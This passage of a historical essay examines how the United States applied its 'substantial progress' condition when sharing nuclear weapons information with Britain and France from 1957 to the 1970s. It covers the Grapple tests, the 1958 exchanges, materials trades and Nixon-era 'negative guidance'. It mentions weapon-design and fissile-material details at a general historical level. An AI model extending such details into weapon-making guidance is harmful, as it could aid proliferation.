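Norman Dombey, a physicist, and Eric Grove, formerly of the Royal Naval College, thought nearly all of the finding rested on Grapple. In *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* (London Review of Books, 1992), they wrote that "substantial" progress meant knowledge of the Ulam-Teller design, the two-stage arrangement that Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller worked out at Los Alamos in 1951. They cited no document for this, and the law suggests otherwise, since plain fission bombs count under the Act and the committee's definition appears to have depended on the variety of a country's weapons and its capacity to make them.

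Britain had most of that before the first Grapple test. It had built reactors at Windscale to make plutonium and a plant at Capenhurst to enrich uranium, and it had tested fission bombs in Australia since 1952. In November 1953 the air force received its first Blue Danube, a bomb of 20 to 40 kilotons that weighed around ten thousand pounds. Its new long-range bombers began to carry the weapon in 1956. Aldermaston was also working on Red Beard, a bomb of similar power that weighed a fifth as much.

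The weak point was variety, because in early 1957 the air force had one type of bomb in service and another on the way. Grapple helped mainly through Orange Herald, rather than the hydrogen bomb. Aldermaston turned Orange Herald into a large fission warhead called Green Grass, leaving out the boosting that had failed and cutting the uranium to about 75 kilograms. By September 1958, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee* (1958), Britain had a high-yield fission bomb in its stockpile. This was almost certainly Green Grass, and it gave Britain a second kind of usable weapon.

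Strictly speaking, the hydrogen bomb was not entirely Britain's own work either. Even under the 1946 ban, the United States had shared intelligence on the Soviet test of 1953 and let the British collect air samples during the American hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, which provided clues but not designs. Dombey and Grove credit the main British idea to John Ward, a theoretical physicist who joined Aldermaston from Princeton in 1955 and told them he had worked out the two-stage principle within six months. By Ward's account, Penney was unenthusiastic, and Ward soon returned to the United States.

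So the legal finding could have rested on Britain's fission bombs and its industry. The hydrogen bomb probably mattered more to the politics. In late 1957, Strauss doubted that the committee would ever agree to give the British hydrogen bomb secrets, and he advised drafting the bill vaguely enough not to provoke the committee. Once Britain had exploded its own hydrogen bombs, the United States had much less left to keep secret from it.

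### Whether Britain bluffed

In 1957 the British government let the public believe that it had achieved more than it had. It said that the first three Grapple tests were "in the megaton range", and the journalists who watched Orange Herald from HMS *Alert* reported a hydrogen bomb. It was not one, but the government kept that secret until the end of the Cold War. In the 1980s, under pressure from an Australian Royal Commission, the government explained that "megaton range" could mean anything from a few hundred kilotons to several megatons.

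Dombey and Grove went further in the London Review of Books, arguing that none of the four devices tested in 1957 was a hydrogen bomb in the modern sense, and that the tests were meant as much to impress the United States as to develop a weapon. Cook's obituary, which Penney co-wrote, described one Grapple device as a "fallback" that used a lot of fissile material. Herbert York, an American physicist who watched Short Granite, told them he had judged from the size of the fireball that its yield was less than half a megaton. A declassified American report on the 1958 exchanges listed a British high-yield fission bomb and two boosted fission designs, which seemed to match the three early tests. *British H-bomb tests in 1957 'were a bluff'* (Bellamy, 1992) reported Dombey and Grove's view that the tests had probably fooled even the Americans for a while.

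Later evidence supports part of this. They were right about Orange Herald, and York's estimate fits the 300-kiloton figure for Short Granite. But the two Granites were two-stage devices that performed badly, not boosted fission bombs passed off as something else. They took Grapple X for another fallback test, largely because the obituaries did not call it thermonuclear, but it was the 1.8-megaton success. They had warned that official secrecy might have led them into mistakes.

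There is now little doubt that Britain misled the public, but whether it misled the Americans matters more here, because a condition that a country can meet by bluffing is a weak safeguard. In 2017 the journalist Fred Pearce revived the charge that it had, writing that Orange Herald misled members of Congress into thinking that they would be sharing science with a fellow hydrogen-bomb power. McCabism (2017), a personal blog, replied by quoting Lorna Arnold's history *Britain and the H-Bomb* (2001). Arnold wrote that weapon debris, radio signals from the explosions and air-pressure readings had shown the tests to be only partly successful, and that the British had regularly helped the Americans to take measurements at their trials. She also wrote that nobody had seriously contemplated a thermonuclear bluff. The historian John Baylis had similarly argued in 1994 that false reports would not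 have deceived the Americans, because their observers helped to analyse samples from the radioactive clouds.

This reply is strong because an explosion scatters traces of the bomb's materials, and a laboratory with experience of hydrogen bombs can learn a lot from them. An American air force monitoring team also worked from Penrhyn Island, a few hundred miles from the tests.

Dombey and Grove's own article contains evidence against deception. It describes a meeting in Albuquerque in the autumn of 1957, where British designers had to explain their weapons while the Americans only listened. An American general attended to make sure none of his physicists said too much. According to Carson Mark and Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos, the British first presented fission and boosted designs, and the Americans were polite but not very interested. After a break the British showed a two-stage design they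 had not yet tested, which impressed the Americans, partly because its second stage was spherical. The Americans used cylinders, which were easier to simulate on a computer.

The two physicists were recalling events from thirty-five years earlier and may have some details wrong. But if the account is even roughly right, then before Congress saw a bill, the British had told American weapon scientists what they had and had not achieved. The untested design may well have been the one the British fired soon afterwards in Grapple X.

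Congress is harder to judge, since the views of individual members are not on record here and some may have believed the newspaper stories about Orange Herald in 1957. But Britain did have the hydrogen bomb by June 1958, so a member who had concluded from those stories that it did would have been right by the time of the vote.

Bellamy found another hint of bluff in a 1958 exchange in Parliament. Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the opposition, asked why Britain needed more hydrogen bomb tests if it already had the bomb. Macmillan replied that Gaitskell would have spoken more responsibly if he had accepted an offer of a private briefing. Bellamy took this to mean that the 1958 tests were the first real ones, but it need not mean that. After Grapple X, Britain had a hydrogen bomb that used a lot of costly uranium and might not survive a nearby explosion, and either problem was reason enough to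 keep testing and to keep quiet about why.

### The meetings of August and September 1958

American and British weapon designers met in Washington on 27 and 28 August 1958 for their first full exchange since the war. The AEC sent its deputy chairman, Willard Libby, and the heads of the three weapons laboratories, including Bradbury and Teller. Britain sent Penney and Cook from Aldermaston and Sir Frederick Brundrett, the chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence.

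The Americans described nine of their weapons, from artillery shells to hydrogen bombs. In a written report and fuller spoken accounts, they covered each weapon's size, weight, shape, yield, quantity of nuclear material, mechanical and electrical design, vulnerability, and safeguards against an accidental nuclear explosion. In return, the British described seven designs, including Green Grass and most of the Grapple Z devices. Britain had detonated one Grapple Z device, Pendant, five days earlier, and the others were on Christmas Island, still to be tested.

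In its report to the Joint Committee, dated 6 November, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wrote that it became obvious at the first meeting that Britain had reached an advanced state in both fission and thermonuclear weapons. It added that certain British advances appeared likely to benefit the United States. Later accounts sometimes drop the word "likely" when quoting this. The AEC was also not quite neutral, since it had recommended the agreement in July and was now telling the committee that the recommendation had been sound.

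American and British designers met again in Albuquerque from 15 to 17 September, and this time the Americans handed over blueprints, specifications of materials, and theoretical and experimental results. The British provided similar information on their stockpiled fission bomb, a 2,200-pound thermonuclear bomb, two boosted designs and a few other devices, including a planned 1,500-pound thermonuclear weapon. Afterwards the AEC judged that British two-stage devices corresponded to what American designers had known in about 1954 or 1955. In one other area, which is redacted in the released copy, it rated British knowledge as equal to or somewhat better than American knowledge in 1956. The AEC did not want to adopt any complete British weapon, but it thought particular British developments might improve American ones.

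That puts Britain three or four years behind in the most important technology, two months after the finding that it had made substantial progress. The law best suited a country like Britain, which was well advanced but still had something to gain.

Macmillan took a more favourable view. He wrote in his diary that the Americans had expected the exchange to be "all give", and that in some respects Britain was as far advanced as they were or further. Both accounts can be true, because he wrote only "in some respects". The Americans were certainly interested in Halliard, but they preferred a heavier version to the one the British had planned to fire, so Cook changed the test programme to suit them. Macmillan was also pleased because he could defend a test in Parliament more easily if the Americans wanted its results.

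Corner estimated that the September meeting had given British scientists two years' worth of knowledge. His estimate is the nearest thing to a measure of uplift for the whole exchange. It is one man's judgment and hard to check, but it is plausible beside the AEC's figure. If the Americans were three or four years ahead and supplied blueprints but not the experience behind them, a gain of two years is about what one might expect. The Americans also gained something, since each side had solved problems that the other was still working on, but nobody seems to have put a number on their gain.

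Two scientists from Los Alamos watched a large British test in September and received details of the instruments that measured it. The AEC invited British observers to tests in Nevada in October, and the two sides met again early that month to discuss instruments. In late October, the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) sponsored a fourth meeting, where the two sides compared what they knew about Soviet weapons because disarmament talks with the Soviet Union were due to open in Geneva on 31 October.

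### Whether the Americans first held back the hydrogen bomb

One common account of the agreement appears to contradict itself. It says the United States would share information only on weapons similar to those Britain already had, which for the immediate future would exclude thermonuclear weapons. But it then lists the nine designs that the Americans disclosed in August, including the Mark 27 and Mark 28, both of which the AEC's report calls thermonuclear.

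Neither the agreement's clause on weapon information nor the Act excludes hydrogen bombs, so any limit must have been a policy that American officials adopted when deciding what to release. They could adopt such a policy because the agreement lets the country that owns the information judge whether the other needs it. They could also drop the policy without amending the agreement.

They seem to have dropped it within weeks. By mid-September the AEC had given the British blueprints and specifications for the Mark 28, and some information connected with two thermonuclear bombs still in development, the TX-41 and TX-46.

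The most likely reason is the policy itself. If the rule was to share information on weapons like those Britain had, the exclusion lasted only as long as the Americans doubted that Britain had real thermonuclear weapons. Once British designers could describe working two-stage devices in detail, the rule covered American two-stage designs too. Macmillan gave much the same explanation at the time, writing to Plowden that the Americans had been amazed by how much the British already knew, and that this had done a great deal to persuade them to hand over more than they had probably intended. He was praising his own scientists and had every reason to exaggerate, but his account fits the dates.

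If this reading is right, the Americans applied two near-peer rules. Congress used the first to decide whether Britain could receive anything, and officials then used a second, unwritten one to decide what it received. Britain's hydrogen bomb, which the law had not required, mattered mainly to the second decision.

### Red Snow

The Mark 28 impressed the British designers more than anything else they saw. Its warhead was lighter than Green Grass and used far less fissile material. Britain decided to build its own version, called Red Snow, for the Yellow Sun bomb and for Blue Steel, a missile launched from British bombers. Adapting the design for British manufacture was cheaper than finishing a purely British hydrogen bomb. It was also the only lawful way for Britain to get a weapon of this design, since neither the Act nor the agreement allowed the United States to transfer a complete weapon.

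A Yellow Sun bomb cost £500,000 with the Red Snow warhead and £1,200,000 with the earlier Green Grass. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of Red Snow, the American design, because Green Grass was a stopgap fission bomb that used a great deal of enriched uranium, and almost any decent hydrogen bomb would have been cheaper. A fairer comparison would be with a production weapon based on the Grapple Z tests, but Britain never built one.

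Red Snow also changed the role of British research such as Grapple, which now mattered less as a source of weapons and more as a qualification for receiving them. Aldermaston had spent four years learning to make hydrogen bombs, but the air force went on to carry a British-built copy of an American design. The skill was still useful, because engineers who had never built a two-stage weapon would have struggled to adapt someone else's.

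### The 1959 amendment and the trade in materials

The 1958 agreement used only part of what the law allowed. Apart from information, it covered one complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, with fuel for ten years, which ended the argument that had embarrassed Eisenhower in 1956. Admiral Rickover had suggested the sale. British naval officers had been studying his submarine programme, and he thought their questions were delaying his work on the Polaris missile submarines. Buying a reactor would let Britain proceed with its own submarine. The plant went into HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in 1960.

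Britain needed a second agreement to obtain weapon parts and nuclear material. The two governments signed it on 7 May 1959, and it came into force on 20 July, which fits the full sixty-day wait that now applied. The UK Government's *Amendment to the Agreement for Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (1959) let the United States supply non-nuclear parts of weapons and weapons systems, fuel for military reactors, and nuclear material for the weapons themselves if Britain needed it to improve its capability. Britain was to send nuclear material and equipment to the United States for military purposes. The governments also dealt with the Act's awkward punctuation by stating that the parts of a weapon, like those of a missile or aircraft, had to serve British training and readiness.

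They also tightened the rule on passing secrets to third countries. Under the 1958 text, either side could pass on the other's secrets with the other's permission, or if it learned that the other had already given the third country the same information. Under the amendment, the country that owned the secrets could give permission only after meeting all the requirements of its own law for making the transfer directly. Another ally therefore could not use Britain to get around the substantial progress condition.

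Most of the trade in materials was British plutonium for American uranium. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium to the United States and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium. A few grams of tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, can greatly boost a fission bomb. The uranium replaced production at Capenhurst, though much of it became submarine fuel rather than bomb material. The reasons for the transfer of another 470 kilograms of plutonium remain secret.

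Early in 1958 the Joint Committee had objected to a proposed trade in which the United States would pay $30 a gram for plutonium that cost Britain $12 a gram to make. The committee evidently objected to the price rather than to sharing weapon designs with Britain.

### Dependence

Britain soon came to rely on the United States for its nuclear forces. It could not afford to develop a full range of weapons, and once American designs were available, it had little reason to develop its own. In 1963 it agreed to buy Polaris missiles, and later bought Trident, fitting British warheads to both. The British Trident warhead appears to closely resemble the American W76. According to Britain's National Audit Office, which checks government spending, most of the money for developing and producing the warhead went to the United States, which also supplied special materials and some components.

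Britain also moved its testing to the United States. It never tested in the atmosphere again after Grapple Z, and from March 1962 it exploded its devices underground in Nevada. When President George H. W. Bush stopped American testing in October 1992, British testing stopped too. The decision shows how much control Britain had given up under the arrangement, even though it was not aimed at Britain. Britain also could not freely sell or share what it had learned. The CIA concluded in 1974 that much of Britain's sensitive nuclear and missile technology had come from the United States, and that Britain could not legitimately pass it on without American permission.

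Dombey and Grove found it ironic that Britain had built a hydrogen bomb to influence American nuclear policy and ended up with the United States holding considerable power over its own. Their point is fair but incomplete, because Britain also got a more modern force than it could have paid for alone, and the United States gained plutonium, ideas and an ally with better weapons. The agreement had also limited British freedom from the beginning, since each country may use what it receives only for defence plans "in the mutual interests of the two countries", except where they agree on civil uses.

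Britain met the condition in 1958 and did not have to meet it again, so its dependence on American help never threatened its right to receive more. After a few decades of that help, it would have been hard to tell whether Britain could still meet the condition.

The agreement has outlasted every weapon the designers discussed in 1958. Its main text never had an end date, although after the first ten years either government could withdraw from the exchange of information at set intervals by giving a year's notice. The arrangements for parts and materials had an end date, originally 31 December 1969, so the two governments had to keep renewing them. On 14 November 2024 they removed that end date.

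## How France was judged under the same test

France exploded its first atomic bomb nineteen months after Eisenhower signed the 1958 amendments. It was the first country whose standing under the substantial progress condition was in real doubt.

### Spaak's mistake

In July 1959 American officials learned of a memorandum by Paul-Henri Spaak, the secretary general of NATO. Spaak believed that the United States was ready to treat France like Britain in military nuclear matters. The State Department told its embassy in Paris that this was "entirely incorrect" and that someone should correct him promptly. It feared that President Charles de Gaulle would otherwise get "dangerously inaccurate ideas" about American policy and the mood of Congress.

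On 14 July the Joint Committee had sent the Senate a report on several new agreements, including one to supply France with fuel for a submarine reactor. The report also reaffirmed the committee's definition of substantial progress, under which a few tests were not enough. France therefore had notice, seven months before its first explosion, that the explosion alone would not meet the condition.

French officials still seem to have hoped that a nuclear test would help. According to the CIA's *The French Nuclear Weapons Program* (13 November 1959), France probably wanted its first test to be as sophisticated as possible to meet the American legal requirements for exchanging weapon information. The analysts inferred this, and the released text cites no French document for it, but it fits well with the questions French officials asked in April 1960.

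The CIA also estimated that France's reactors at Marcoule had yielded 15 to 25 kilograms of plutonium suitable for weapons by mid-1959, and could produce about 100 kilograms a year from late 1960. France was building a plant at Pierrelatte to enrich uranium, but the CIA did not expect it to produce weapon-grade uranium before 1965. The agency knew little about French weapons research and had never identified the main scientists. But it concluded that the first French weapons would be the product of "an almost completely native effort", because the Americans and British had supplied little beyond unclassified information and test equipment. France therefore had a better claim to self-reliance than Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

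### The first two explosions

France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960. The State Department said only that the test was not unexpected. Eisenhower's staff prepared him to be asked at his press conference four days later whether France now qualified for information as Britain did. The draft answer in the Eisenhower Library's *Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference* (1960) was that he had already made his general views clear and did not care to spell them out, since "many factors" were involved. This avoided a plain no, though perhaps only out of tact towards an ally.

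The reporter who brought up the French test asked whether it worried the president or strengthened the West. Eisenhower replied that it was "only natural" for first Britain and then France to have done this. He hoped the larger nations could now agree to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

Eisenhower was willing to share more with France than the law allowed. The week before, he had spoken in favour of giving allies more, and the White House then had to explain that it had no amendment to the Act before Congress or in preparation. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, a guide to declassified documents, says he was willing to share nuclear weapons technology with France but the Act prevented it. Others in his government, including Dulles until his death in 1959, were uneasy about helping the French, and proposals in 1960 to loosen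 the Act for France met opposition.

### McCone in Paris

France exploded a second bomb on 1 April. On 8 April, according to the State Department, the AEC authorised negotiations with France on a training agreement. The AEC's chairman, John McCone, left for Paris the same day and met the leaders of the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique, the French atomic energy agency, on 11 April.

Much of the meeting was about civil projects, and McCone was accommodating. The agency's scientific head, Francis Perrin, wanted highly enriched uranium for an experimental reactor, and McCone saw no obstacle that could not be overcome. The AEC had just told the French that it would not object if they ordered unclassified American parts for the enrichment plant at Pierrelatte. McCone called enrichment a very sensitive field, but said he wanted to be as helpful as possible with the unclassified part of it.

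Pierre Couture, the agency's chief administrator, then raised military cooperation. According to the U.S. State Department record, he asked how the two tests affected France's eligibility as a nation that had made substantial progress. McCone answered that, under the statute and the committee's report, France could not be considered to have made enough progress to receive help with weapon design. Couture also asked whether the United States would like to send a mission to learn more about French progress. McCone saw no advantage for France in that "for the time being".

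McCone declined to send a mission, even though the committee's definition depended on things a visitor could inspect, such as laboratories and factories. Five months earlier, the CIA had admitted how little it knew about French weapons research, and the French were now offering to fill that gap.

He may have thought the answer too obvious to need a visit. France had exploded two bombs and had no nuclear weapon in service, whereas Britain had been supplying fission bombs to its air force for nearly five years when it qualified. If the committee required a variety of weapons, France would have failed whatever a visit to its laboratories found. A visit would also have been politically awkward, because it would have encouraged the French to expect a favourable decision.

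McCone's third refusal, on help with underground testing, was based on the test-ban talks at Geneva, not on French capability. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating an end to nuclear tests there, and he said that helping France to test would call American sincerity into question. Perrin replied that American help on underground tests might let France join a ban much sooner, though he said this was only his own opinion. His colleague Bertrand Goldschmidt pointed out that a ban need not end the American agreement with Britain, so it need not rule out one with France either. McCone conceded that this might be right, but would not predict the outcome of the talks.

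### The hint about uranium

Goldschmidt then asked whether France was more likely to get enriched uranium for weapons than information on how to make them, and stressed how much Pierrelatte would cost. McCone thought it was possible to distinguish between the two. He made no promises, but said that the following year the climate might have changed enough for a favourable reaction to a French request. He saw no reason to take formal steps before the end of 1960.

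The Act did not make this distinction. Section 91c required substantial progress for weapons uranium too, so if France failed the condition for one, it failed for both.

McCone knew the law well, so he was probably thinking of a change in it or in how the committee read it. His reference to the climate suggests this, since Americans would elect a new president and Congress that November. There was also a sensible policy reason to treat uranium and weapon designs differently. Uranium reveals nothing about how American weapons work, and a country that uses up what it received must ask for more, whereas a design stays useful for decades and the recipient can pass it on.

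In another respect, uranium would have helped France more. The CIA estimated that without foreign supplies, France could make only plutonium weapons until at least 1965. American uranium would have removed that limit years earlier and spared France much of the cost of its plant at Pierrelatte. Perrin said at the meeting that the "really heavy commitments" to the plant would come late that year, which is when McCone thought a request might first make sense. France went ahead with the plant.

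### Submarine fuel and training

France could still receive a good deal of help without meeting the condition, because Congress had applied it only to help with weapons themselves. Under the 1959 agreement, the United States would supply highly enriched uranium for a land-based prototype of a French submarine reactor.

Soon after the agreement, Perrin told McCone that France had only one facility where it could test the fuel under radiation, and that its civil agreement with the United States barred any military use of it. He asked whether the tests could take place in America. McCone foresaw difficulties with every solution but expected to find an acceptable one.

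Britain had received far more under the same provisions, including a complete submarine reactor, while France got only fuel for a reactor it had to design itself. The Act would have let the president give both countries the same help, so this difference came from policy. Part of the reason was de Gaulle's attitude to NATO. He had withdrawn France's Mediterranean fleet from NATO command in March 1959, and members of the Joint Committee were still asking about those ships two years later.

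The 1961 agreement allowed the United States to share information with France for training and planning. It also covered non-nuclear parts of weapons systems, but excluded weapons, parts of weapons and nuclear material. Officials gave examples at a public hearing that September, recorded in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes With the Republic of France* (1961). French crews could already practise on their own aircraft, but to finish their training they needed information on loading an American bomb and monitoring it in flight. The parts might include equipment for attaching the bomb to an aircraft, and dummy bombs for practice.

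The senators and representatives wanted assurances that none of this would help the French nuclear weapons program. Senator John Pastore, the vice-chairman, asked whether the agreement changed the American policy of not helping France develop and test nuclear weapons. U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department said that it did not change the policy in any way. Pastore then said that the members had already settled these questions in closed session and were repeating them for the public record.

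Witnesses described the agreement as essentially the same as those with five allies that had no nuclear weapons programme. France had by then exploded four bombs, but the law only distinguished countries that had made substantial progress from those that had not, so its tests gained it nothing in this agreement. At France's suggestion, the title referred to cooperation in "the operation of atomic weapons systems", whereas the Italian agreement's title referred to "the uses of atomic energy".

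French policy did more than French tests to win approval for the agreement. Kennedy (1961), in *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Agreement With France for Cooperation*, asked for quick approval because of the Soviet threat to West Berlin and praised de Gaulle's "staunch and determined position" in the crisis. Johnson told the committee that this firmness had contributed to the legally required finding that France was making substantial and material contributions to mutual defence. Some members wanted more from France in return. De Gaulle would not allow American nuclear weapons on French soil except under complete French control, and Representative James Van Zandt hoped the agreement would help bring American air units back to French bases.

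### Kennedy's statement of August 1963

At a press conference on 1 August 1963, Kennedy said that he recognised France as a nuclear power under the Atomic Energy Act. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France* described this as a strong hint that he would offer nuclear help if France cooperated in NATO's nuclear defence. His remark contradicted what McCone had told the French three years earlier, after France had exploded two bombs. But it could not authorise a transfer, and the 1958 amendments do not use the phrase "nuclear power".

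The wording of the Act had not changed in the meantime. France had gone on testing and moved its tests underground late in 1961, so it had a stronger claim than in 1960. It was also preparing a bomber force that would start to carry French bombs in 1964. This probably did not meet the committee's definition, since France still had no variety of weapons in service. Kennedy either took a broader view of the Act than the committee had or was counting on French progress in the near future.

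American interests had changed too. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had just agreed on a treaty to ban all nuclear tests except those underground, to be signed on 5 August, and Washington wanted France to join. Kennedy said that he and the British had asked France how cooperation could develop "if there were a test ban". Perrin had suggested a similar bargain to McCone, who had treated help with testing as an obstacle to a ban. By 1963 Kennedy could see such help as a way to extend a ban to France.

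No exchange followed, because Kennedy and de Gaulle disagreed about NATO. Kennedy recalled that he had offered France Polaris missiles in December 1962, after agreeing to sell them to Britain. The British had been prepared to place their nuclear forces under NATO, but he thought the French had found such a proposal unsatisfactory. De Gaulle wanted to reorganise the alliance and disliked the word "integration", which Kennedy called a good word. Kennedy thought the problem involved how the West organised its defence as well as how the Act was interpreted.

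Kennedy also worried about Germany. He had written to Macmillan that aiding the French programme would make the Germans significantly more likely to eventually want their own nuclear weapons (Burr, 2011, *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help*). Some Pentagon officials wanted to help France, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk resisted them. In April 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's White House made opposition to the French nuclear force formal policy. Two years later, de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command, and the 1961 training agreement was suspended.

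### Advice without designs

President Richard Nixon, who took office in 1969, secretly reversed the policy. That December the French armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for help with ballistic missiles. After meeting President Georges Pompidou in February 1970, Nixon decided to be "forthcoming". The help was narrow at first, according to the Wilson Center guide. In 1971 Nixon approved what his staff called "minimal aid", which would make existing French missiles more reliable without helping France develop new ones. He also approved talks on nuclear safety, with instructions not to share weapon designs.

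Help with missiles mostly avoided the substantial progress condition, because a missile that carries a warhead is not itself an atomic weapon under the Act. The French soon wanted more than missile help. In the summer of 1973 their defence minister, Robert Galley, twice came to the United States in secret to ask for help with the next generation of weapons. His requests included "negative guidance" on part of the French warhead.

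Under negative guidance, French designers would describe what they were doing or considering, and American experts would tell them whether they were on the right track. The Americans would not hand over any drawings or specifications. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Galley, "We can say, 'That's the wrong way.'" Kissinger believed this did not need the consent of Congress, and Galley agreed that choosing between two methods should not require it.

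The legal theory was weak because an American expert could judge a French design only by drawing on Restricted Data. Burr compares the method to twenty questions, a game that works because short answers carry information. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one possibility out of 1,024. Telling a designer that an approach will fail can also save the years it would take to find out.

Negative guidance imposed its own capability test, because only a country with competent designers could propose serious options and make use of yes-or-no answers. In this respect, the method was a near-peer rule that required no finding by the president and no definition from the committee.

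How much advice the French received is uncertain. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the arrangement in *Foreign Policy* in 1989, after interviewing more than a hundred former officials. He said that Americans had given negative guidance. The documents confirm that Galley asked for it and that Kissinger liked the idea, but they do not show when anyone provided it. Kissinger wanted to make Galley "drool" and then give him little for a while. At the end of 1974, a Pentagon official described the new requests as "essentially dormant".

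The record for 1975 supports the same conclusion. President Gerald Ford widened the missile programme that June but excluded Restricted Data. In August the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, told him it would help "if you could tell more to our people negatively". By autumn Kissinger's own staff no longer relied on his theory. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, one of his aides, told the French that the White House had promised only to look at the problem, and that the Atomic Energy Act was an obstacle.

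That does not prove Ullman wrong. He thought the collaboration was probably most intense under President Jimmy Carter, who took office in 1977, and few papers from those years are public. Some of his sources doubted that anyone knew what American scientists told their French colleagues over lunch once they had permission to talk. Such conversations would have left no record, and the White House could hardly have controlled them.

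### Whether the help was lawful

Ullman wrote that the cooperation "almost certainly has violated U.S. law". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reported that the White House confirmed the cooperation but said it had been entirely consistent with the Act. The White House cited the 1961 agreement, which it said had resumed in 1972, and a 1985 amendment covering the safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities. The newspaper also suggested that Ullman had overlooked Kennedy's 1961 request that Congress amend the Act.

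That last point is mistaken, because Kennedy had asked Congress only to waive the waiting period for one agreement. The agreement also does little to justify negative guidance, since officials had assured the committee in 1961 that it would not provide information to significantly assist French weapon design. It could justify many of the other exchanges, however. Ullman conceded that most of the exchanges had avoided weapon design and that much of the technology was unclassified.

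In WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, the French defence analyst Bruno Tertrais argues that Washington may have violated the spirit of the Act on some issues, and at times perhaps the letter. He thinks the 1985 agreement brought the cooperation into line with American law. As far as anyone knows publicly, he writes, the United States never gave France a warhead design or anything similar that France could not have developed alone. In 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World*, the French government confirmed that it had received American technical help but denied that its nuclear forces depended on foreign technology.

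### Capability, wording and policy

An official applying the committee's definition honestly would have refused France in April 1960 on capability alone, however cooperative de Gaulle had been. France had shown that it could explode a bomb, but not that it could supply its forces with several types of nuclear weapon.

Eisenhower was sympathetic to France, and without the committee's definition he could have made a respectable legal case for an agreement from the Act alone. He might still have lost, since many of his own officials opposed helping the French. But the argument would have been about whether the United States wanted to help France, and McCone could not have ended it by pointing to a report.

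US policy towards de Gaulle is clearest where the condition did not apply. France did not have to meet it to get help with a submarine reactor, but still received much less than Britain. Kennedy later said France was a nuclear power under the Act, but the two countries still made no agreement on weapons. His offer of Polaris missiles shows that he was prepared to do a great deal for France, but he wanted French forces inside NATO's arrangements, and de Gaulle refused.

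By 1973 France had tested a hydrogen bomb and had nuclear weapons on aircraft, land-based missiles and submarines. It almost certainly met the committee's definition, even though John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, told Kissinger that the French had the "worst nuclear program in the world". Nixon could have proposed a formal agreement to share weapon information, as Eisenhower had with Britain, but he would have had to go to the Joint Committee, and other governments would have found out. His officials worried about how West Germany and the Soviet Union would react, and that other allies would ask for the same help. They also had to consider the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which the United States had recently joined.

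Kissinger therefore judged France by its foreign policy. He wanted the aid to draw Paris closer to Washington and to keep Western Europe from uniting against the United States. He told Schlesinger, the defence secretary, that the "real quid pro quo is the basic orientation of French policy". When the two governments fell out over the Middle East war of October 1973, the Americans let Galley's requests lapse, although French designers were as capable as they had been that summer.

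## The argument for sharing only with states that are already capable

The treatment of Britain and France shows how officials applied the "substantial progress" condition, but not whether it was sensible. The argument for the condition rests on four premises, which its supporters stated separately and with varying conviction.

1. *A country that already makes atomic weapons gains little that is dangerous from help with them.* Senator Anderson of the Joint Committee came closest to this view. He extended the substantial progress condition to the non-nuclear parts of weapons, so that nobody could pass around what he called a "do-it-yourself" atomic bomb kit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *High Court Grants Dayton Passport* (1958), a newsletter named after its lead story.
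2. *Such a country has something to give in return.* Eisenhower and Macmillan relied on this in their declaration of October 1957, printed in Hansard (1957). They called national self-sufficiency "out of date" and wanted the free countries to combine their resources and share tasks.
3. *Refusing to help makes an ally repeat costly work.* Macmillan's government told Parliament that partnership would let the free world use its resources "most effectively", according to Hansard's *Prime Minister's Visit to Washington*.
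4. *A country with nuclear secrets of its own has reason to guard its ally's, and practice in doing so.* This premise is harder to pin on anyone. The nearest thing to it is the preamble to the Mutual Defence Agreement, reprinted by Butler (2004), in *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement*. In it, both governments said they believed they could exchange secrets "without risk" to either country's security. The Act asked only that the risk not be unreasonable.

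Strauss's position is unclear. In 1949 he had opposed supplying Britain with bombs, but in January 1958 he took the administration's draft bill to Congress, and that draft was looser than the final law. He may have cared more about the benefits of cooperation than about Anderson's worry, or the loose wording may just have been a tactic he had recommended.

All four premises are reasons to share with a capable ally. The argument for sharing *only* with capable allies also requires that the premises not apply to less advanced ones, but some of them do.

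### Already advanced, but still in need of help

The first premise, that a capable country gains little from American help, is hard to reconcile with section 144c, which is still in force in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*. Congress allowed help only where it was "necessary to improve" the recipient's weapon capability, and help that added little could hardly meet that condition.

Together with the substantial progress condition, this admits only countries that are advanced but still have much to learn. Among these, a country that has only just qualified usually has the most to gain. Britain was in this group in 1958, when by one estimate a single meeting gave it two years' worth of knowledge.

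A capable recipient does gain a lot, so a better argument for sharing only with capable states is that most of what they gain isn't dangerous. A country's first bomb changes what it can threaten to do to its enemies much more than a later bomb that is cheaper or lighter. Some help even makes weapons less dangerous, such as the information on preventing accidental nuclear explosions that the Americans gave Britain in August 1958.

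But improvements can matter a lot too. If a new design needs half as much plutonium, the same stock makes twice as many bombs, and a lighter warhead may fit on a missile that could not carry the old one. The United States welcomed these gains because it expected Britain to remain an ally. That was a judgment about British policy, which inspecting British laboratories could not have confirmed.

Beginners do not always gain the most from help. A bomb design is of little use to a country with no fissile material and no engineers who can follow it. *Importing the Bomb* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, describes how Iraq tried and failed for ten years to enrich uranium by several methods, including centrifuges, metal cylinders that must spin at about the speed of sound. It also cites Alexander Montgomery's argument that states without practical experience still struggle after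 they receive help. Libya got a weapon design and enrichment technology from Pakistan but never built a bomb, though it gave up its programme for political as well as technical reasons.

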